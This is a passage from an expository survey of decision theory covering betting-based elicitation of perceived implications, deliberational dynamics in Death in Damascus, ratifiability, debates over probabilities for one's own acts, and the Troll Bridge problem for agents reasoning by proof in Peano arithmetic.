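Herrmann studies ideally rational agents to separate the problem of self-knowledge from the limits of real minds. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, don't assume that agents are ideally rational. They want to use an agent's bets to find out which statements it thinks imply which others, even if its logic is bad.

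Suppose a bet pays if any statement on a list is true. An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a list that already contains ψ never makes the bet more attractive to her. If she thinks ψ is true whenever φ is, she won't expect adding φ to improve her chance of winning.

They apply the definition to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and 85 per cent considered it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Such a subject would presumably pay more for a bet that wins if Linda is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller than for one that wins only if she is a bank teller. If so, the subject doesn't perceive that being a feminist bank teller implies being a bank teller.

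Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that if an agent's preferences among bets are transitive, meaning she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, one can describe her beliefs with a set of states. Each statement is true in some of the states, and she perceives that φ implies ψ exactly when ψ is true in every state in which φ is true. She regards these states as possible, but some of them may be logically impossible.

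Bets can also distinguish between explanations of the same mistake. Perhaps subjects understand "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Or perhaps they understand "and" to mean "or", so every bank teller counts as a "bank teller and feminist". If a bet already wins on "bank teller and feminist", letting it also win on "bank teller" makes it more attractive under the first explanation but makes no difference under the second.

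An agent can then improve in two ways. One is to rule out states. Someone who learns that it is freezing can rule out rain and conclude that any precipitation will be snow. The other is to correct her view of which statements are true in her states, without ruling any out. Someone who realises that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers improves in this second way. An agent that works out what its own code returns is in a similar position, since it too learns something without observing anything new.

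The theory also covers mistakes about the consequences of one's own choice. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. The correct answer is red or blue with equal probability. The subject sees a signal that is right two times in three, then votes alongside two computers that know the answer. If the answer is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. The subject wins 20 dollars if the majority votes for the correct answer.

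Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if the answer is blue. She should therefore vote blue whatever her signal. If the computers vote independently, this wins about 94 per cent of the time, while following the signal wins about 87 per cent of the time. Even after 40 rounds, 80 per cent of subjects didn't vote strategically. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin model them as understanding the computers' rules but treating "my vote decides the result" as unrelated to whether the answer is blue.

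Neither these subjects nor the theory that describes how they deliberate assumes that they are ideal reasoners. But the theory can't identify spurious counterfactuals. An agent certain that it won't take the 10 would pay nothing extra for a bet that also wins if it does take the 10. By the definition, the agent therefore perceives that taking the 10 implies everything, including getting nothing and getting a million. To learn what the agent really expects from the 10, an observer must offer the bets while the agent still thinks it might take the 10.

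### Judging another agent's choice

Taylor concedes that nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. A choice that is undetermined for one agent may be determined for the other, so the two accept different conditionals about it. Suppose an onlooker runs the agent's code and learns that it takes the 5. Every conditional about the agent taking the 10 is then trivially true for the onlooker, who can't use any of them to show that the agent made a mistake. The agent has the same difficulty when it looks back on its own choice. Taylor considers this relativism the main problem with nonrealism, and it is partly why she came to prefer policy-dependent source code.

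A nonrealist could ask the onlooker to judge the choice by the conditionals that the agent accepted before choosing. This works when an agent ignores its own beliefs, for example by taking the 5 while believing that the 10 pays more. But by this standard, the agent that proved that the 10 pays nothing would have done nothing wrong, since every step of its proof was valid and it took the option it believed was better.

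## The view that deliberation should be modelled as a process

A nonrealist chooses by the beliefs she has while undecided, but those beliefs can change as she starts leaning towards an option. Deliberational decision theory, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in the 1980s, therefore treats deliberation as a process an agent should complete before acting.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). A man in Damascus knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death is waiting in the other city. Death has already predicted where he will go, and predicts well. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is there and that he should stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he has reason to think he should leave.

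Suppose that Death is in the city the man goes to with probability 0.9, that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and that travelling to Aleppo costs 1. Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death is there is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A causal theorist holds Death's location fixed while comparing the cities, so their values are

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

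U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

At p = 0.5, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 5, which seems to favour staying. But if the man becomes certain that he will stay, p falls to 0, and Damascus is then worth 1 and Aleppo 8.

Skyrms's remedy is for the man to become a little more confident that he will stay, and then calculate again. wo's *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulation of Skyrms's models, uses an updating rule called Nash dynamics. Write P(A) for the agent's current probability of doing act A, and U(A) for what A is worth given its current beliefs. The value of its present state of indecision, or status quo, is the average

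VU = Σ P(A) × U(A)

The covetability of an act is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

Cov(A) = max(U(A) − VU, 0)

The agent's new probability for A is

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ Cov(B))

where the sum runs over all the available acts B, and k is a positive constant. The higher k is, the more slowly the agent changes its mind.

If k = 10 and p = 0.5, the status quo is worth 4.5, so Damascus has a covetability of 0.5 and Aleppo has none. The man's new probability of going to Aleppo is 5 / 10.5, or about 0.476. He then recalculates what each city is worth and repeats the process.

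| Step | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 4.19 | 4.81 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 3 | 0.454 | 4.37 | 4.63 |
| Resting point | 0.4375 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

At p = 0.4375 neither city looks better than the status quo, so the rule no longer changes anything. Frank Arntzenius shows in *No Regrets* (2008) that such a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the updating rule is continuous. His proof uses Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a suitable region to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Schwarz points out that the guarantee depends on how the model represents indecision, and that in other models some decision problems have no resting point.

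### Testing correctness at the end

The man did not have to assume that his final choice would be correct. He could start from any probabilities for his own acts, because the test is whether any option looks better at the end than the mixture he has settled on. In the earlier case of two closed boxes, an agent that assumed it had picked the better box valued both options at 10 dollars. A deliberational agent that leans towards the left box learns nothing from this about the boxes' contents, so it still values the right box more and becomes more and more confident that it will take that one.

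Richard Jeffrey proposed a related test, which he called ratifiability. A ratifiable act is one that still looks best once the agent supposes that it has chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it does A. Then A is ratifiable if

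U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B

Taking the left box fails the test, because the right box would still be worth 4 dollars more. The agent supposes that it chose the left box, but doesn't suppose that this choice was correct.

Skyrms also proves a limit on how far an agent can presuppose its own correctness. Suppose that an agent will learn something before it acts, perhaps just by thinking, and will then do whatever has the highest expected utility. If the agent is certain of this in advance and knows how it would break any tie, it must also be certain that it will do something ratifiable. This is because if Aleppo is the better choice after every train of thought that would lead the man there, it is also the better choice given only that he goes there.

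But given that he goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9, and given that he stays, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 8, so neither city is ratifiable. A man certain of choosing correctly would therefore have to give both cities probability zero, although he knows he will be in one of them. Skyrms's own example is a "mean demon" who predicts the agent's act perfectly and punishes it, with a loss of 50 for one act and 100 for the other. In problems like these, an agent whose norm is to maximise causal expected utility can't coherently begin by assuming that it reasons correctly.

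The resting point avoids this contradiction. Given the man's final beliefs, both cities have the same expected utility, so he can expect to maximise expected utility wherever he goes, as long as he doesn't know which city he will pick.

### Where to be at midnight

The man still has to be somewhere at midnight, and a probability of 0.4375 doesn't determine where. On one reading, he should choose at random with those odds. Arntzenius rejects this reading because people seldom have a suitable chance device in their heads, and having one would give them a different problem with infinitely many options. He tentatively suggests that making a "mixed decision" just means ending deliberation with particular probabilities for one's acts. He admits it is odd that, on this view, decision theory evaluates those probabilities and doesn't determine which acts are rational.

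Arntzenius accepts the oddity because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Joyce (2011) disagrees in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. He thinks an agent should reason its way to the resting point, but that causal decision theory already requires this. Under his principle of Full Information, an agent should act on its current valuations only if they reflect all the freely available evidence about what its acts will cause. A blackjack player can work out whether to take another card before looking at her face-down card, but she would be foolish to act on the answer. Similarly, how good an option looks can be evidence about its consequences, and the agent can get that evidence just by thinking.

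Joyce applies the principle to a case that Andy Egan devised against causal decision theory. You are aiming a gun at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hands shake. People with the lesion shoot eight times in ten and always miss, whereas people without it shoot one time in ten and always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. At first, then, shooting is worth

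0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

Egan argued that causal decision theory therefore recommends shooting, and that this is wrong. Joyce replies that once you notice that shooting looks good, you become more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion. Your confidence stops changing when the probability of the lesion is 0.25 and shooting is worth 0. At that point, according to Joyce, you may shoot, hold fire or toss a coin. You will regret whichever act you choose, but you then think it only 25 per cent likely that you would be right to regret shooting, and 75 per cent likely that you would be right to regret holding fire. Joyce stands by this verdict even if almost everybody who shoots has the lesion.

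Others have tried to avoid such a permissive answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an option. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) argues that Arntzenius's approach relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's. Gallow and David Barnett measure how ratifiable an act is by how much better or worse it looks than its rival once the agent has chosen it. Going to Aleppo scores 0 − 9 = −9 and staying scores 1 − 8 = −7, so the man should stay. Jack Spencer objects that this proposal sometimes forbids the option the agent is going to take, even though it has better prospects than all the others.

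In 2014 Ahmed raised a more serious problem for the causal theory. Suppose, with the figures used here, that the man can pay a fee of 0.1 to let a coin choose his city, and that Death can't predict the coin. The coin saves him half the time and sends him to Aleppo half the time, so it is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 4.4

At the resting point each city seems worth 4.5, so he refuses the coin. He would refuse it whatever he believed about Death, because the values of the two cities always add up to 9, so the better one is worth at least 4.5. But men who choose for themselves meet Death nine times in ten. If they go to Aleppo at the frequency given by the resting point, they average 0.1 × 10 − 0.4375, or about 0.56.

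A causal theorist can answer that the man's choice doesn't bring Death to the city, just as two-boxing doesn't empty the opaque box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead takes Ahmed's example to show that causal decision theory allows for too narrow a range of ways in which outcomes could depend on acts. Longer deliberation doesn't settle this disagreement, because the man gets the figure of 4.5 by holding Death's location fixed, and he does that at every step.

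### What the updating rule takes for granted

The updating rule is itself a norm. Decision theorists say that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability only of acts that beat the status quo, and raises their total probability whenever there are any. Pacuit notes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that all such rules have the same resting points. The choice of rule can still affect whether an agent reaches one. With k = 1, the man's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.33, then to 0.68 and 0.18, and eventually alternates between about 0.13 and 0.83 without settling.

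Joyce justifies seeking the good by appeal to an agent's beliefs about herself. If she thinks that she is free and that she maximises expected utility, then learning that an act looks best is evidence that she will do it. So the process contains a modest assumption of correct reasoning. The agent must expect her acts to follow her evaluations, but she needn't assume that her final choice will be right. This assumption isn't circular, because someone can check that each step follows the formula without knowing which option is better.

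But it can fail. Joyce considers a variant of the shooting case in which shooting is better whether or not you have the lesion, but the lesion directly fixes how likely you are to shoot. You could then know that shooting is best and still think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that you won't shoot. Joyce says that you couldn't regard yourself as fully free in that case.

Some rules can't rescue an agent that is already certain of a bad choice. Joyce mentions one that multiplies an act's probability by its value relative to the status quo, on a scale where the lowest value is zero:

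P′(A) = P(A) × U(A) / VU

Under this rule, an act with probability zero keeps probability zero, so an agent that has proved it will take the 5 would never raise its probability of taking the 10, even if it correctly valued the 10 at 10. Nash dynamics would raise that probability. But if the agent believes that the 10 pays nothing, both rules leave it with the 5, because the process takes the payoff for each act in each state as given.

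When deliberation has several resting points, the one the agent reaches also depends on where it starts. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who perfectly predicts the agent's act and gives it a reward of 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. An act that the demon didn't predict would bring nothing. If the agent starts out 90 per cent confident that it will do the first act, that act seems to be worth 0.9 and the other only 0.2. As it deliberates, it becomes more confident that it will do the first act, and it ends up with 1 when it could have had 2. It gets the 2 only if its initial probability for the second act is above one third.

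Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point that no other resting point beats. He thinks she would be there from the outset, and that the step-by-step process serves only to show that resting points exist. But if she were at the lower resting point, she would stay there under the updating rule. Preferring the higher one requires a further norm, by which she compares complete states of mind instead of acts.

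The agent also needs a way to value acts at each step, and causal and evidential theorists again disagree about how to do this. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist moves towards taking both boxes from any starting point. Jeffrey and Eells hoped that an evidential theorist who deliberated for long enough would do the same. They thought that the predictor can foresee a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her choice should give her no further evidence about the prediction.

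Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Skyrms found that this doesn't reliably work. In Skyrms's model, the agent has one probability that the million is there if she takes one box and another if she takes both. The gap between these probabilities shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of what she will do. Taking one box looks better as long as the gap is more than 0.001, the ratio of 1,000 dollars to a million. An undecided agent therefore moves towards taking one box and stops just short of certainty, while an agent who starts nearly certain of taking both boxes takes both. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions behind this result and constructs models that do lead the agent to take both boxes. He finds that evidential and causal decision theory then conflict only if the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

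Attitudes to risk can also change the valuations. In *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, Solomon examines how the process interacts with Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent care about more than the average outcome.

### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for its own acts?

Every step of the process uses the agent's probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that an agent can have such probabilities while it is deliberating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction. He rejects both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory for allowing these probabilities, and thinks Newcomb's problem rests on the same mistake.

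One argument for this view concerns betting. Decision theorists often measure how probable a person considers an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose that someone has no preference between tea and coffee, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket for 9 dollars that pays 10 if she drinks tea. She buys the ticket, drinks tea and makes a dollar. By this measure, she gave tea a probability of at least 0.9. But she would have bought the same kind of ticket on coffee, and the two probabilities can't both be that high. Her willingness to bet on a drink shows that she is willing to drink it, but it doesn't necessarily show that she expects to.

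The other argument is about control. Someone choosing between tea and coffee regards the choice as up to her, whereas someone predicting it regards it as something to find out. If the chooser became certain from her past habits that she wouldn't drink tea, it is hard to see how tea could still be an option for her. An agent that has worked out what its own code returns is in much the same position.

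Joyce answers the betting argument by comparing a bet to a thermometer, which can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. Just as the liquid still has a temperature, an agent can have a probability that bets fail to measure. For example, if somebody offers the man in Damascus a prize worth 1 for staying, Damascus becomes worth 2 + 8p, and his resting point moves from 0.4375 to 0.375.

Joyce argues that a free agent need not base her beliefs about her own acts on the evidence she had before deciding. Deciding to drink tea gives her new evidence that she will drink it, however rarely she has drunk it before. Her belief depends on her decision, so it doesn't reduce her control over what she does.

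Joyce also points out that causal decision theory doesn't need probabilities for acts, because the only probabilities in its formula for expected utility are those of states. That reply doesn't help a deliberational theorist, whose updating rule contains P(A). It helps Arntzenius least of all, since he thinks these probabilities are what decision theory evaluates.

Skyrms suggests a different reason to allow probabilities for one's own acts. The same event can first be a consequence of an earlier choice, then an act, and then part of the past. On Monday, a person can surely have a probability for what she will drink on Friday, and on Saturday she can have one for what she drank. Levi has to say that her probability disappears while she is choosing. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, adds that it is hard to model how beliefs change during deliberation without treating acts as propositions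 that can be more or less probable.

Levi's view would also leave the man in Damascus with less information about where Death is. He needs some probability that Death is in Aleppo. If he can't have a probability for his own choice, he can't calculate that probability from 0.1 + 0.8p, and noticing that he is about to leave tells him nothing about where Death is. If he considers Death equally likely to be in either city, he will stay in Damascus, although he knows that Death usually finds the people who stay.

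The argument from control is harder to answer once the man's deliberation reaches its resting point. Until then, his probability can represent how strongly he is inclined to go, and he expects to revise it. At rest, he is supposed to be 56.25 per cent confident that he will stay, although he has finished deliberating, knows that he is free to do either, and thinks neither is better. Joyce can treat this figure as a by-product, because he thinks the man may simply pick a city. Arntzenius takes the figure to be the decision itself, and the man can reach it without having decided whether to leave Damascus.

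## Whether an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of faulty reasoning

The man in Damascus treats his choice as evidence about where Death is. A choice can also be evidence about the reasoning behind it, as it was for the chess player who thought only a muddled player would give up a queen. This kind of evidence is decisive in the case of the troll at the bridge, because whether the bridge stands depends on how well the agent reasons. Sam Eisenstat found the main results about the problem, and Demski presented them in 2019 in *Troll Bridge*.

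The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic. If it crosses the bridge and Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, the agent gets 10. If it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If it doesn't cross, it gets 0. Most people who have thought about it believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an outsider would tell the agent to cross.

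### A proof that the bridge will explode

The agent searches for proofs of statements like "if I do this, I get that". It takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if nothing beats staying. Since it can easily prove that staying gets it 0, in effect it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing gets it 10. Demski notes that this kind of agent isn't easily fooled by spurious counterfactuals in problems like five-and-ten.

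Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason about itself as follows.

1. Suppose D is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then it has found a proof that crossing pays 10, because its program doesn't let it cross otherwise.
4. Crossing can't pay both 10 and −10. From the two proofs together, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
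5. But the agent's search ended after finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can verify those steps. So it also proves that the agent does cross.
6. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if D is provable, then an agent that crosses gets −10. In other words, if D is provable, then D.
8. By Löb's theorem, D is provable.

The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge, unless Peano arithmetic really is inconsistent.

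The order of the suppositions matters. In Demski's version, we first suppose that the agent crosses, then apply Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general, because the theorem requires a proof of "if D is provable, then D" that doesn't rely on a further assumption. The order above avoids this problem because D already includes crossing.

Demski doesn't think the refusal to cross is odd. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent agent of this kind can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. He does, however, find the agent's certainty crazy. It ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has proved that the bridge would explode. Since the bridge explodes only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the agent is reasoning as if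 crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One commenter thought the reasoning looked sane when paraphrased this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and replied that the reasoning is neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane.

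Another commenter defended the idea that the agent controls arithmetic. The commenter argued that if someone reasoning in Peano arithmetic saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, that would make arithmetic inconsistent too, so in this sense the ball controls arithmetic as much as the agent does. Demski answered that an agent can rule out the contradictory ball without first believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Peano arithmetic proves that nothing both happens and doesn't happen. He didn't directly object to an agent making arithmetic inconsistent by doing what arithmetic proves it won't do. He objected that the agent seems to believe in the explosion only because it believes in it, and that agents who think this way do badly.

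The commenter wasn't persuaded. An agent with this program crosses only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so it has reached a true conclusion about what kind of agent it is. It requires a certainty that nobody can have, but that isn't a mistake in its reasoning.

The proof also depends on the agent staying by default. If the agent instead crosses whenever its search finds nothing, crossing no longer shows that the search succeeded, and line 3 fails. Demski responds by making the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent acts by default. He thinks the proof then works again, though he hadn't checked this in detail. The objection that the agent is trying to control arithmetic no longer applies to this version, but the agent still expects an explosion on circular grounds.

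### An agent that could take the risk

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks its logic is 99 per cent likely to be consistent, crossing seems to be worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.80

One commenter expected such an agent simply to cross. *Troll Bridge* argues that it refuses.

This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it gives crossing or staying probability 0, it takes that act, which is a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

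Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose that it crosses. The agent accepts what it has proved, so it expects −10 from crossing and can't have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing leads to the explosion, then crossing does lead to it, and by Löb's theorem this is provable.

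This argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, crossing would be a good bet as long as the bridge had more than about one chance in ten million of standing. The agent would still refuse, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. Demski thinks this version shows an outright mistake. He was willing to accept that the agent that relies on proofs might be sane, since it would take a risk only if something had gone wrong with its logic. The probabilistic agent could have crossed as a calculated risk, so it has no prior reason to consider crossing dumb.

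Demski compares the agent in Troll Bridge to the evidential agent that gives up smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Both agents treat an act they are considering as if they had observed it. He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he has never been satisfied with the usual version.

Real agents don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. The commenter who expected the agent to cross then objected that an agent may cross if it hasn't yet found the proof of disaster. The commenter concluded that "provable" has to mean "provable by the agent's own limited search", and that Löb's theorem might not apply to such a search. Demski replied that a bounded version of the theorem exists. It needs extra assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof, but he thinks the argument can be made to work.

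Crossing at random now and then doesn't show an agent that the bridge holds, because chance isn't a good reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge on those occasions too. Demski considers random exploration a close relative of the chicken rule. The chicken rule has an agent take any action to which it gives probability 0. Small changes turn this into random exploration, first by including actions with a very small probability, then by having the agent take every action occasionally by chance. He claims that an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

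A troll that punishes exploration can also defeat agents that learn by trial and error and do no logical reasoning. They are punished whenever they experiment, so they may never learn to cross. But an agent that starts out expecting enough from the bridge crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses this dependence on starting beliefs to test whether a problem is a real Troll Bridge. The agent must fail whatever it believed at the start, and it must still seem to us that it could just cross and be fine. Suppose the troll also blew up every bridge that the agent had no record of crossing safely. No agent could ever build up a record, so every agent would fail, but their failure wouldn't seem unreasonable to us because they couldn't have crossed safely.

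Agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid proving spurious counterfactuals, but the rule also lets the troll's argument work. Demski won't abandon it because of Troll Bridge alone, since spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we might have to accept agents that fail it.

### Right for an observer, wrong for the agent

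Someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should run, because given what they know, the agent crosses only if its logic is inconsistent. One commenter argued that this is why the proof seems both correct and mad: it uses the right conditionals for an observer and the wrong ones for an agent deciding what to do. The state of the logic controls what the agent does, not the other way round, so while the agent deliberates it should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he had been pointing to.

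A further exchange tested the distinction with a case in which the bridge is safe if and only if the agent would decide to cross. Reasoning "if I cross, then it is safe" seems sensible here, but a ban on inferring hidden facts from one's own choice would rule it out. The reply was that an agent may know that the bridge is unsafe and that it won't cross. The agent then knows that the bridge is safe if and only if it crosses, because "the bridge is safe" and "the agent crosses" are both false, but it is still right not to cross.

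The exchange stops there, but the same ban would settle Newcomb's problem. An observer who sees an agent take only one box should infer that it contains the million. If a deliberating agent is not allowed to use the observer's inferences, it has to hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. A one-boxer who wants to cross the bridge has to explain why her choice bears on the prediction but not on arithmetic. Functional decision theory suggests an explanation, since the predictor's forecast depends on the output of her decision function and the consistency of Peano arithmetic doesn't. To use this explanation, she needs a way to find out which mathematical facts depend on which, and Yudkowsky and Soares left that problem open.

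### What the troll counts as a bad reason

Another commenter suggested that an evidential agent could pass by choosing carefully what to think about. It could reason that it is generally sensible, conclude that the bridge will probably hold, stop thinking, and cross.

Demski asked how the agent would know when to stop reasoning. If it stops because it has seen the proof of disaster, it has stopped too late. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but early conclusions are usually the least reliable. The commenter then proposed letting the agent undo harmful thoughts by returning to an earlier state of belief. Demski didn't favour this either. A predictor might reward one act and punish all others, but only if the agent has realised that it does this. An agent that realised this and then forgot it would act as usual and be punished.

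The same commenter raised a harder possibility, that crossing for a bad reason means crossing despite a proof that crossing turns out badly. If there is such a proof and the agent crosses anyway, the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. This argument works against nearly every theory of counterfactuals. The only agents that escape it are those that expect staying put to be at least as bad as an explosion.

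Demski replied that this definition assumes an answer to the question of how to evaluate acts. A troll that punishes everyone who departs from proven implications will punish agents whose theories allow counterfactuals to depart from them. The only surprise is that it also punishes agents that follow their proofs faithfully. He would define bad reasons separately for each theory, as reasons that its own defenders would agree look bad. He admits that this has a drawback, because some defenders of the agent that relies on proofs have told him that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls the consistency of arithmetic, so its reasoning isn't bad and the problem is unfair. He thinks the case against that agent depends almost entirely on whether they are right.

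The commenter also tried to turn the argument against Demski's own view that counterfactual expectations should match what happens when the agent acts on them. If the troll punishes agents whose expectations are wrong, and the agent has proved that crossing pays −10, then an agent that crosses in the hope of 10 must have wrong expectations. Demski pointed out that, inside the argument, a proof by the agent doesn't by itself show that what it proved is true, so nothing yet shows that the expectations are wrong. The commenter conceded the point but still worried about any agent that would cross while holding a proof that crossing is disastrous. Demski said that he was making exactly this sacrifice, and that any solution needs something like it, because an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will fail.

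### Supposing that the logic is sound

The proof fails at line 6 if the agent assumes, while imagining that it crosses, that its reasoning is correct. It then cannot conclude from crossing that its logic is inconsistent, so in the imagined case the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.

By Gödel's theorem, however, a consistent agent can't prove the consistency it is holding fixed. It could instead adopt it as an axiom. If it adds "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic, it can prove that a bridge guarded by the original troll is safe, and it will cross. But if the troll checks whatever logic the agent uses, it now checks the stronger system, which can't prove its own consistency either, and the agent can again prove that crossing leads to disaster. The agent could go further and add an axiom stating that its whole system, including that axiom, is consistent. But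 a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge.

Calling the assumption a supposition instead of an axiom doesn't help. If the agent proves what follows from the supposition and acts on the result, it is in effect deciding with the stronger system that includes the assumption. An agent that relies on proofs can therefore safely assume correctness only for a weaker logic than the one it decides with. A referee can check every line of the agent's proofs and still not know that the axioms will never produce a contradiction. Soundness seemed an unproblematic norm when the referee only had to check inferences, but here the agent needs the system itself to be sound and has to assume this without proof.

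An agent that acts on expectations has a better defence. Eisenstat first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, meaning any theory in which what the agent expects to happen if it acts can differ from what it can infer from the act. As *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains, the proof fails at a different step for such an agent. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and then finds a proof that crossing leads to disaster. The proof doesn't have to change its counterfactual expectations, so it still crosses because crossing looks better. That is an ordinary reason for crossing, so the troll does nothing. Since a proof of disaster wouldn't lead to disaster, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent never finds such a proof or has to act against one.

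This seems to be an insight. The other agents' crossing was a sign of faulty reasoning only because they would have taken it as one, so an agent that refuses to draw that conclusion from its own crossing makes the conclusion false.

But the agent needs only to refuse that inference, and doesn't need to assume that its reasoning is correct. Say it has recently derived two incompatible results, and for that reason gives its logic only a 40 per cent chance of being consistent. Crossing the original bridge is then worth

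0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

and it should stay. An agent that assumed correct reasoning would value crossing at 10 and walk onto the bridge, ignoring the best evidence it has. Like the pilot who was short of oxygen, it should keep the doubts it already had.

### Do short proofs reveal the right counterfactuals?

Demski's agent happened to have sensible expectations. One early idea about where such expectations would come from was to compare the lengths of proofs. In five-and-ten, "if I take the 10, I get 10" has a short proof based on the payoff in the universe's program. The spurious "if I take the 10, I get nothing" can only be proved through a longer argument about what the agent will do. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q is what would happen if P were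 true. Participants who couldn't find a counterexample started to call it the "trolljecture".

Eisenstat found a counterexample. According to Demski, Troll Bridge was invented to refute this kind of proposal. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second always yields 5. The agent takes the first act if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10. Otherwise it takes the second.

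Suppose the agent takes the first act and doesn't get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent. The search must also have succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves that the first act pays 10. Peano arithmetic can also verify the search, so it proves that the agent takes the first act, and hence that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can't do if it is consistent. The supposition therefore fails, and Peano arithmetic proves that the first act pays 0 and has no proof that it pays anything else.

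According to the conjecture, an agent that took the first act would get 0, and arithmetic would turn out to be inconsistent. Intuitively, the agent would get 10. Even if an agent that doesn't know whether arithmetic is consistent should be unsure which answer is right, it shouldn't be certain of the less plausible one.

The example also doesn't depend on comparing a proof with no proof. If the agent gives up its search after a fixed length, Peano arithmetic can prove that the first act pays 10, because a proof can trace the program's run and show that the agent doesn't take that act. The misleading proof stays short, but this one must be longer than the agent's limit, or the agent would have found it and taken the first act.

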